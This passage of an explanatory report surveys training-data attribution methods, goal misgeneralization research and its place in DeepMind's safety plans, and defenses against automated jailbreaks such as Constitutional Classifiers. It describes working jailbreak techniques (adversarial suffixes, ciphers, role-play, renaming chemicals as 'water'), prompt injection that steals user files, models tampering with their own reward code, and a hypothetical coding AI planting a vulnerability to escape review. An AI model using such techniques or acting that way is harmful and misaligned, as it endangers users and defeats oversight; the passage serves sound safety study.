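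Attribution results also depend heavily on the choice of method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. It found little agreement in how the training data was ranked by methods that use different kinds of information, such as gradients and word overlap. Two teams auditing the same dataset with different methods could therefore flag quite different documents, and they would have to retrain the model to find out which team was right.

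### MAGIC and the cost of accuracy

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) largely solved the accuracy problem for small fine-tuning runs. It works backward through every step of training to calculate how the final result depends on the weight of each example, whereas influence functions use only the finished model.

A one-parameter model shows how this works. Suppose the parameter starts at 0 and each training step moves it halfway toward the next number in the data. Training on 1 moves it to 0.5, and then training on 2 moves it to 1.25. The first number contributed 0.5, but the second step halved that contribution, so MAGIC assigns the first number an influence of 0.25. It assigns the second number an influence of 0.75. Both values are exactly right, because training would end at 1 without the first number and at 0.5 without the second. But if both numbers are removed, MAGIC predicts a drop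 of 1, while the true drop is 1.25. Its predictions get worse as more data is removed because it adds up individual effects and ignores how they interact.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of 1 percent of the training data. It scored 0.96 on a small image classifier and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned to follow instructions. The earlier methods they tested did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. Quirke and colleagues later found a similar score for MAGIC, 0.983, in their GPT-2 test.

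However, each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as the training run, which is practical for a short fine-tuning run but not for pretraining a frontier model. Researchers must also control the training process and keep it smooth, so that small changes to the data weights have well-behaved effects. One way to ensure this is to start the analysis after the first few hundred steps, but then MAGIC can't measure the influence of the data used in those steps.

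In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed to handle many queries. They run the backward calculation on weighted mixtures of queries, then use the results to estimate the training data's influence on each query. Their two algorithms beat the alternatives at a range of budgets, but the largest language model they tested had only 92 million parameters.

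### Cheaper alternatives

Bayesian influence functions avoid the Hessian, the enormous matrix in the original formula. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) take many noisy training steps around the finished model, which produces a large number of slightly different versions of it. In each version they record the loss on every training example and every query. If the losses on an example and a query tend to rise and fall together, the example is influential:

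influence = −Cov(loss on the training example, loss on the query)

A negative value means that giving the example more weight should lower the loss on the query.

This method matched EK-FAC at predicting retraining results for an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, but did worse on a 14-million-parameter language model. On the largest language models tested, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC with 400 training sequences and 18 queries. The researchers did not retrain those models, so this result covers only speed. The speed advantage also shrinks as the number of queries grows, because EK-FAC can reuse its main calculation. Kreer and colleagues (2026), presenting the work at a conference, put the method's current limits at about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens.

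The other two methods use directions in a model's activations. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) wanted to keep attribution from relying too heavily on the wording of a single answer, as it had with Anthropic's smallest model. The team, from the nonprofits FAR.AI and EleutherAI and the University of Toronto, replaced the answer with a direction that tracks a trait such as malice, then looked for the training examples that strengthen that trait.

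They tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave more generally. After they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, a judge model rated it much less "evil." Concept Influence did best on all four datasets, and the conclusions largely held for Llama3.1-8B. It took about as long as ordinary influence functions. The simplest approximation, which compares each example's activations with the chosen direction, was 20 times faster and still competitive. However, the task was easier than a real investigation because half of each dataset was deliberately bad examples.

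*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) examines a flaw that nobody had planted in OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. The model complied with some harmful requests when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words." The researchers, from the California Institute of Technology and the interpretability company Goodfire, found the problem by clustering changes in the model's behavior together with the training examples that pointed in the same direction. They did not have to specify in advance what to look for.

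The model's developer had trained it on 378,341 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as better. Another model had graded the responses, and in some pairs it rated a harmful answer above a refusal. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the two responses matched the unwanted change in behavior. Removing 30,000 pairs and retraining cut the rate of harmful responses by 63 percent, to 2.9 percent. Swapping which response was marked as better in those pairs, instead of removing them, cut it by 78 percent, to 1.7 percent. Ranking the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for using a language model to judge each pair. Both alternatives also reduced the behavior less.

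This is the most encouraging result for safety work because the flaw arose in ordinary training and the researchers confirmed its source by retraining. But it covers only one behavior in one model family, and paired responses suit the method unusually well because each pair contains a contrast.

The table compares these methods, although a correlation across random deletions and a fall in harmful behavior measure different things.

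| Method | Study | Model and retraining test | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Quirke and colleagues | GPT-2, random deletions | Correlation of 0.257 | Large one-time calculation, reusable across queries |
| MAGIC | Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, random 1% deletions | Correlation of 0.97 | 3–5 training runs per query |
| Bayesian influence functions | Kreer and colleagues | 2-million-parameter image model; 14-million-parameter language model | Matched EK-FAC on images, worse on language | About 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models tested |
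| Concept Influence | Kowal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, targeted removal | Best of four methods at reducing "evil" behavior in Qwen2.5-7B | Similar to influence functions; simplest approximation 20 times faster |
| Probe-based attribution | Xiao and Aranguri | OLMo 2 7B, targeted removal and label switching | 63% and 78% less harmful behavior | About $30 to rank 378,341 pairs |

### What Bergson makes available

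Bergson, an open-source library from EleutherAI, lets outside researchers run many of these methods. It includes EK-FAC and the first public implementations of MAGIC, TrackStar and SOURCE. SOURCE, a compromise that divides training into a few segments instead of following every step, scored 0.387 in the GPT-2 test. The library can store gradients for reuse, spread work across several machines and check scores by retraining. It can also trace behaviors that a judge model has to grade, such as manipulative answers, to training data.

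Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to look for individual tokens that teach a model hazardous biology. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, most of them from the text collection that accompanies the WMDP benchmark, and scored each token. Removing the 10 percent with the highest scores raised the model's loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, about 21 times the effect of removing random tokens. A developer could use token scores like these to remove a few sentences from a training document instead of discarding the whole document.

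Even with the software, outsiders often lack the access they need. MAGIC and SOURCE require versions of the model saved during training, and companies that release open-weight models often publish only the final version. In that case, outsiders can trace the effects of their own fine-tuning but not of the company's pretraining.

### What the labs report

Labs have both the training data and the saved versions, so they could apply attribution to their own models before release. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic investigated several odd behaviors, including unexpected switches from one language to another. Its case studies rely on other tools:

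- Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Attribution graphs map how features inside a model combine to produce an output. Despite the name, they don't trace the output to training data.
- Sparse autoencoder features are patterns in the activations that often correspond to recognizable concepts.

These tools examine what the model is doing when it responds. They can suggest what kind of training data to look for, but they don't score the training examples.

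Investigators have practical reasons to start with them. An investigator can use them on a finished model without processing the training corpus. The influence formula assumes a fixed dataset, but much of an assistant's behavior comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own changing outputs. The retraining studies also suggest that a team may not be able to predict from a list of influential documents what would happen if it removed them.

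Based on the public research, influence functions therefore count as "studied at lab scale" at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Either company may use them internally without having said so.

This is arguably a successful transfer. Anthropic and DeepMind took a method that university researchers had brought to machine learning and made it work at a much larger scale. Researchers at universities and nonprofits now test, reimplement and improve on what the labs published.

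Influence functions have succeeded as a research tool, but their value as a safety measure is unproven, because neither lab's study showed that they made a model safer. A lab could change that assessment by tracing a flaw in one of its own models to particular training examples, changing them, and showing that the retrained model improved more than one retrained after random changes to its data. Xiao and Aranguri did this for OLMo 2, which is the most practical result so far, but their work came from outside the frontier labs and used activations instead of influence functions. They could do it only because OLMo 2's developer had published the training data.

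## How did goal misgeneralization go from a video-game experiment to a lab research program?

Google DeepMind took the concept of goal misgeneralization (the competent pursuit of a wrong goal) from existing research, along with a handful of small experiments that show it happening. The company now treats goal misgeneralization as one of two ways training can produce a misaligned model.

### Three ways to miss a coin

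CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and obstacles. Suppose a developer trains an agent to play it and later finds that the agent keeps missing coins. There are three possible explanations:

- The reward was wrong. The developer rewarded the agent for moving right, assuming that this would lead it to the coin. The agent runs past the coin and earns a high reward for doing so. Researchers call this specification gaming.
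- The agent lost its competence. The reward was right, but the new levels look different, and the agent walks into monsters or gets stuck.
- The agent misgeneralized its goal. The reward was right and the agent still dodges the monsters, but it runs past the coin to the end of the level.

A misgeneralizing agent scores badly on a reward that was correct all along, so rewriting the reward doesn't help. This distinguishes it from an agent that games a wrong reward, which scores well on that reward. Langosco and colleagues also argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than a loss of competence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

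### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco and colleagues modified CoinRun so that the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. They trained it on 100,000 levels with different layouts, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward during training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

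Measuring how often this happens is hard because an agent that runs right will often touch the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them, compared with 55.50 percent for a simple script that only moved and jumped to the right. The agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and holes. These figures aren't comparable with the rates in the original experiment, which used a different baseline and counted deaths and getting stuck separately, as failures of capability.

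Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Randomizing its position in just 2 percent of levels made goal misgeneralization much rarer, and more randomization reduced it further. This is encouraging, but a developer can only use the fix after realizing that the coin's position needs to vary. The 100,000 levels already differed in many other ways, and that variety had not prevented the problem.

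The researchers also tested which wrong goal the agent had learned. Since the coin had always been beside a wall, the agent might have been heading for the wall instead of moving right. The training method produces an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current position. The critic gave its highest values near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall. If the actor had learned the same goal as the critic, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. It went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it got that far, which showed that one training run had produced two different wrong goals.

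Their other environments tested different kinds of ambiguity. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. Varying the cheese's position during training did not fix this until the region it appeared in was quite large. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about color or shape, which the training never specified.

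In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The agent learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

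Each training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processing unit, well within the budget of a typical academic group.

### How the idea reached DeepMind

The idea was older than the experiment, and much of it came from outside universities. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of the problem back to at least 2016, mostly in online posts. They took the designs for the cheese maze and the keys-and-chests game from posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. The AI Safety Camp program brought the team together and helped fund the work.

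DeepMind staff were involved in the project before the company published its own paper. Rohin Shah, who had moved to DeepMind from UC Berkeley, advised the project throughout and proposed the name "goal misgeneralization" to replace "objective robustness failure." Laurent Orseau, also at DeepMind, joined late and ran an experiment on the formal definition. Given this overlap, it's hard to say whether DeepMind would have done similar work on its own.

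That definition builds on earlier work by Orseau and others, which distinguishes "agents" from "devices." An agent acts as if it has a goal, while a device follows fixed reflexes. If τ is the path that a trained system takes in a new environment, the system misgeneralizes its goal when it earns a low reward and, on average,

*p*(τ | agent) > *p*(τ | device)

Each side is an average over many possible goals or sets of reflexes. Orseau tested the definition on artificial paths across a 20-by-20 grid. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, and 0.0674 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The formula can therefore separate clear-cut cases, but the researchers had constructed those cases for the test. They acknowledged that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

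### What DeepMind's paper added

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, offered a definition that applies to any learning system. They begin with two settings of a model's parameters that perform equally well in training but behave differently in a new situation. Training could produce either. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the new situation:

1. the model is capable of the intended task;
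2. its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal; and
3. its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

A model is "capable" of a task if someone could quickly tune it to do the task, for example with a better prompt or a little fine-tuning. Its behavior is "consistent with a goal" if it already performs the corresponding task well without any tuning. The capability condition was new, and it excludes systems that could not have achieved the intended goal. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything. Shah and colleagues called their account of capability provisional.

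They also repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm. An agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, which suggests that it was only hitting coins by chance. A new agent trained with coins spread over the last 20 percent of the level learned to collect them anywhere, although similarly modest variety had not worked in the cheese maze.

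The paper's most striking new example came from an existing agent that nobody had designed to show the problem. The agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and in training it often had a partner that already knew the order, so it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulating penalties, even though its reward was one of its inputs. It did far worse than a random policy. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary loss of competence and lowers reward much less.

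Two other examples used small grid worlds. In one, an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, it destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields, so it gathered fewer apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this. In the other, an agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As its skill improved, it destroyed nearly all of them and earned almost no reward for a long period before it learned restraint. The agent's own growing skill created this new situation, without any outside change to the environment.

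The language-model example used Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. The prompt contained ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6. Each expression had two unknowns, and in each dialogue the computer asked for their values before giving the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user told it. The sample dialogues all fit a rule of asking at least one question before answering. The mistake is harmless, but it shows that goal misgeneralization can occur in a language model and without reinforcement learning.

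The paper's other language-model example may not be goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues speculated that its fine-tuning had used mostly innocent questions, for which informative answers were always good. However, OpenAI had told the people who rated answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice. In that case the reward was wrong, and the model had not misgeneralized its goal. An outsider who sees only the finished model can't tell which happened.

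A university group could have run most of these experiments. The company's resources mattered for Gopher and for the agent that followed its partner, but the paper's main contributions were a broader definition of goal misgeneralization and a wider set of examples. The paper cautions that many of the examples were designed to show the failure, so they reveal little about how common it is in practice.

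### Is it just distribution shift?

One objection is that goal misgeneralization is a new name for an old problem. Machine learning researchers already knew that models can fail when the data changes (distribution shift), often because the model relied on a feature that only happened to accompany the right answer in training. In an appendix, Shah and colleagues reinterpret several such failures as goal misgeneralization. One image classifier was more likely to label a skin lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Another distinguished wolves from huskies based on snow in the picture. It isn't obvious what is gained by saying that a classifier has the "goal" of detecting rulers.

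Shah and colleagues accept that goal misgeneralization is a subset of these failures, but they give two reasons to study it separately. First, coherent failures can do more harm than random ones, as the agent that followed a bad partner illustrates. Second, although no training method can prepare a model for every possible change, the worst cases would involve a model that hides its behavior because it has information that its designers would object. Researchers could look for that information inside the model or use other models to help expose it, whereas a ruler detector contains no such information.

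The argument about harm is convincing for agents, which can take many competent steps toward the wrong outcome. It is weaker for image classifiers, where even Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities and goals are hard to separate. The argument about remedies depends on deceptive models, and none of the 2022 experiments involved one. More varied training, already a standard response to distribution shift, fixed several of the failures in those experiments.

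### The concept in Google DeepMind's safety plans

Three years later, goal misgeneralization was central to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper says that misalignment has two possible sources, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, and that they can combine. It cites a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models in environments that rewarded minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to tamper with the code for their own reward.

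Google DeepMind's greatest concern in the paper is deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that its developers don't want and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. The paper's example is a coding system whose reward depends on how many of its proposed changes the company deploys. It learns to pursue deployment instead of good code. Once it has more permissions and less supervision, it plants a vulnerability that lets it deploy changes without review. DeepMind's 2022 paper had described a similar system that learned to make people click "merge" on its code.

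According to Shah and colleagues in 2025, deceptive alignment, the most serious misalignment risk in the company's account, requires three ingredients. They consider it very likely that more capable models will be able to plan toward a variety of goals, and they consider specification gaming common and hard to avoid. They are least certain about whether goal misgeneralization, which researchers first demonstrated with a cartoon coin in a video game, will produce an unwanted long-term goal. They rate this anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. They had seen examples of goal misgeneralization, but none in which the resulting goal was long-term.

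Goal misgeneralization also limits how a developer can argue that a model is safe. CoinRun shows that rewarding only good behavior in training does not guarantee that a model learns the intended goal. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how anyone could show that training had covered enough of the situations a model will meet.

### Tests on language models

Experiments on language models are still far from resolving that uncertainty. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the closest counterpart to CoinRun, trained models on multiple-choice questions where the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but the models learned to favor that position, and the change carried over to data outside their training. As with the coin, training gave the models no reason to distinguish choosing the correct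 answer from choosing option A.

This matches the "correct reward, wrong goal" part of the definition well. But a model that always answers A on an ordinary exam also looks incompetent. For this behavior to meet DeepMind's 2022 definition, researchers would need to show that the model could still answer correctly after a little tuning.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests that resemble the keys-and-chests game. A language-model agent moved through grid worlds toward a goal. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it always succeeded. In another grid, it could choose between two equally good routes, one of which had a key that opened nothing. The agent reliably completed its tasks, but useless keys like this one systematically influenced its behavior. The researchers conjectured that training had taught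 it to associate keys with progress in games. This is a milder problem than goal misgeneralization because the agent still reached its goal, but it suggests that associations from training can compete with the goal in a prompt.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralization with emergent misalignment (broad misbehavior after narrow fine-tuning) as forms of unintended generalization. The two overlap, but many emergent misalignment experiments deliberately train a model on bad examples, such as harmful advice, so the feedback itself is wrong. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal.

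### What can developers do about it?

The most obvious mitigation is to include training situations where the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different behavior. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how many such situations are needed and how to find them automatically. Most of the team worked at universities, and one member worked at Google DeepMind.

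Suppose 99 of every 100 training mazes have the cheese in the corner, and an agent earns 1 point for reaching the cheese. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99 points. If training stops once an agent's average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can stop with this agent, even though the agent ignores the cheese. Standard training maximizes average reward, so it can produce an agent with the wrong goal when few enough mazes have the cheese outside the corner.

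The proposed alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. An automated adversary looks for levels with high regret to train the agent on. The corner-seeking agent has no regret on the usual mazes but a regret of up to 1 when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing mazes that expose the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if training brings the worst-case regret close enough to its minimum, the agent will do nearly as well as possible on any mix of the available levels.

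Their experiments used three small grid worlds. In two, standard training misgeneralized until about 10 percent of the levels were revealing, while in the third about 1 percent was enough, so the 2 percent from CoinRun is not a general rule. Training on high-regret levels usually worked with fewer revealing levels. The strongest version succeeded at every nonzero share the team tested, down to 1 in 100,000, but it relied on software that calculated the best possible reward for each level exactly. In the keys-and-chests world, a version that had to estimate this reward did worse than standard training. All the versions also need a correct reward on the revealing levels, which a language model developer may not have for unusual situations.

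Armstrong and colleagues claimed to have solved the CoinRun problem without any rewards from the new levels. Their method, concept extrapolation, is meant to identify the goals consistent with training and how each would apply in a new environment. An agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and recorded images. An algorithm compared these with images from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at one typical image for each candidate and chose the coin. The agent then trained on the new kind of level with that reward. The researchers also tested a "prudent" version that pursued both goals without a human choosing between them.

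| Agent | Levels in which it collected the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Concept extrapolation, pursuing both goals | 65.42% |
| Concept extrapolation, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

This is a real improvement, but calling the problem "solved" goes too far. The agent still failed to collect the coin in 28 percent of levels, and the experiment covered only one game. The agent also had access to the new kind of level before the test, which a developer won't have if the situation is unforeseen. Choosing between two images is easy when one shows a coin and the other a wall, but far more goals may fit a language model's training, and they may be harder to illustrate. The algorithm is also proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check or build on the result.

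Google DeepMind plans to widen the range of inputs a model sees, an approach it calls "robust training." Shah and colleagues propose choosing the most informative cases for human feedback, searching automatically for inputs that cause failures, and continuing to train after deployment. They describe their overall approach as a research agenda with many open problems. On this evidence, goal misgeneralization counts as "studied at lab scale." The company may already use some of these mitigations, but developers have other reasons to train on varied data, such as making their models more capable.

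## How did developers respond to automatically optimized jailbreaks?

Developers began to rely less on training the model to refuse, and added separate classifiers that screen what users send and what the model writes. They also began testing these safeguards with attackers that change tactics when an attempt fails. Jailbreaks have become much harder to find as a result, but testers still find them.

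### What the 2023 attack showed

Zou and colleagues introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated search for adversarial suffixes, which are strings that jailbreak a model when added to a request. The researchers ran it on small open-weight models, looking for suffixes that would work on many harmful requests and several models at once. On Vicuna, one of these models, GCG elicited 99 of the 100 harmful behaviors in their test set.

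Suffixes found this way also worked on some commercial models whose parameters the researchers had never seen, so keeping a model's parameters private was not enough to protect it. Success rates reached 84 percent on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66 percent on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1 percent on Anthropic's Claude. The researchers suggested that the GPT models may have been more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on text from ChatGPT.

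### Why blocking known suffixes is not enough

The four companies that received the preliminary results had a chance to block the suffixes in the paper before it came out. A filter for known strings is easy to add, and it stops people who copy an attack from the internet. But anyone who runs the search again can get a different string, and can do so on their own computer, so the company may not see the attack until someone submits it.

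The underlying weakness also looked hard to fix. Zou and colleagues pointed to computer vision, where researchers had spent about a decade studying small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. Developers almost never used the best defenses, which took too much computation, made models worse at ordinary tasks and usually stopped only a narrow kind of attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about a new jailbreak defense, Anthropic said it still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production.

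### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic left the main model unchanged and added one classifier to screen its inputs and another to screen its outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes this defense against universal jailbreaks, which it defines as techniques that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a subject. The researchers focused on these because a novice trying to make a chemical weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

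Anthropic builds the classifiers in four steps:

1. Staff write a "constitution," a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is not. Listing the permitted content matters because it teaches the classifiers not to block everything that mentions chemistry.
2. A language model without training to refuse (a "helpful-only" model) writes questions that cover each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks.
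3. The helpful-only model also reads descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and writes new attacks. This is a form of automated red teaming, in which one AI system looks for ways to defeat another.
4. Engineers fine-tune two smaller or equally large language models on all this text, plus a supply of ordinary harmless questions. One becomes the input classifier and the other the output classifier.

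Because the constitution's rules are in plain language, staff can respond to a new kind of attack by editing them, generating new examples and retraining the classifiers.

The output classifier's task is harder because users expect to see an answer appear word by word, so the classifier has to judge the answer before it is complete. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as an estimate passes a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.8 and the estimates for three successive tokens are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the system stops at the third token.

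To train this classifier, Sharma and colleagues label each complete answer as harmful (*y* = 1) or harmless (*y* = 0), then minimize

λ × (next-token loss) + Σ (cross-entropy between *y* and *p*(*y* = 1 | first *T*′ tokens))

The sum runs over every position *T*′ in the answer. Cross-entropy is large when the classifier assigns high probability to the wrong label, so the sum trains it to recognize a harmful answer early. The next-token loss is the same as in ordinary pretraining, and λ sets its weight.

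At the start of training, *p* is the classifier's estimate at the current token. Over the first three-quarters of training, the researchers gradually replace it with the highest estimate so far in the answer. This better matches how the system works in use, because it can't take back a decision to stop. Using the highest estimate from the beginning can make training unstable, because only one token in each answer would affect it.

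The output classifier checks the main model's answer, so it can still detect harmful text when a suffix has tricked the model into producing it. Sharma and colleagues name GCG as one of the attacks the classifier mitigates. An attacker could get around the classifier by having the main model answer in a cipher, so Anthropic also trained the input classifier to block requests for coded or disguised answers.

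### Testing a prototype with people

Anthropic first built a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It then used HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programs, to invite 405 people, including academic researchers and experienced red-teamers, to try to break the prototype. About 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic told them how the system was built, and for most of the program it let them resubmit a jailbreak after learning which answers had passed.

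An answer passed if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a helpful-only model typically gave. A language model measured this by comparing each answer with a list of facts that a full answer should contain. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a 90 percent confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400.

None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no single report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. The most successful participants often exploited the grading instead of the classifiers, for example by writing a question so vaguely that it seemed harmless or by getting very long answers that scored points through length alone.

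The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusing that many requests will by itself stop many attacks.

For the next version, the team expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model for the classifiers. They tested it on chemical weapons only, with automatically generated jailbreak attempts that included techniques absent from the classifiers' training. The two sets of results are easy to confuse:

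| | Prototype | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Model used for the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Attackers | About 183 active participants | Automated jailbreak attempts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Effect on ordinary users | About 44% of traffic refused | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |
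| Extra compute for running the model | High | 23.7% |

An increase of 0.38 percentage points is about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. The effect was more noticeable for people asking about chemistry. It also depends on how much the constitution restricts. The false-positive rate was about 1.74 percent when the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution.

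The updated version did well on computation and performance on ordinary tasks, two of the obstacles that had kept defenses out of computer vision products. The automated test was weaker evidence that this version could resist new kinds of attack, because nobody was adjusting their attacks to beat the defense.

### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration of the system to the public for a week and challenged participants to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be borderline universal. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How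 Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid out $55,000.

The successful techniques included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words such as "water." The ciphers worked even though Anthropic had trained the input classifier to block coded communication.

Anthropic argued that a real attacker would have a harder time than the challenge's participants. Participants had an automated grader that told them immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to try the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a real product it could retrain them and investigate suspicious accounts. Both points are reasonable, but the challenge still showed that a few thousand hours of effort could produce a universal jailbreak.

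The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the goal of the earlier, invitation-only test because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues required a jailbreak to work on all ten questions because making a weapon takes many steps. In their illustrative model, an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of succeeding at all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. This is a good argument about novices, but it doesn't cover an expert who already knows eight of the steps and needs help with two.

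Anthropic went on to use Constitutional Classifiers in its products, so they count as "running in a deployed product." In May 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a new bounty program to test them on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now offers rewards for universal jailbreaks that defeat them in deployed systems. Anthropic has since developed a successor that needs less compute, Constitutional Classifiers++.

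### From fixed lists to adaptive attackers

The simplest way to test a safeguard is to collect known jailbreaks, try each one and report the attack success rate, which is the share that succeed. This test has the same weakness as blocking known strings, because a developer can train a model to refuse everything on the list while a slightly different attack still works.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows something about the defense or can see how it responds, and keeps changing the attack to beat it. Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 warns that fixed datasets can give "a false sense of security." It cites a 2025 paper whose first author, Milad Nasr, was one of the Google DeepMind researchers on the GCG paper.

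Most of the adaptive tests in Anthropic's system cards concern prompt injection, which is closely related to jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model misbehave, whereas in a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads while doing a task, such as a web page or an email. The instructions might tell it to send the user's private files to a stranger.

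The February card shows how much the result depends on the attacker. Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking (reasoning at length before it acts) had an attack success rate of 0 percent on one test of computer use, in which the model operates software through the screen. Anthropic then obtained a stronger attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Given 200 attempts at each goal, the new attacker succeeded at least once on 78.6 percent of the goals against the same model in the same mode. On the new test, it still succeeded on 57.1 percent of the goals against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking and additional safeguards.

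A zero on this kind of test may therefore mean only that the attacker was too weak.

### What a 2026 system card reports

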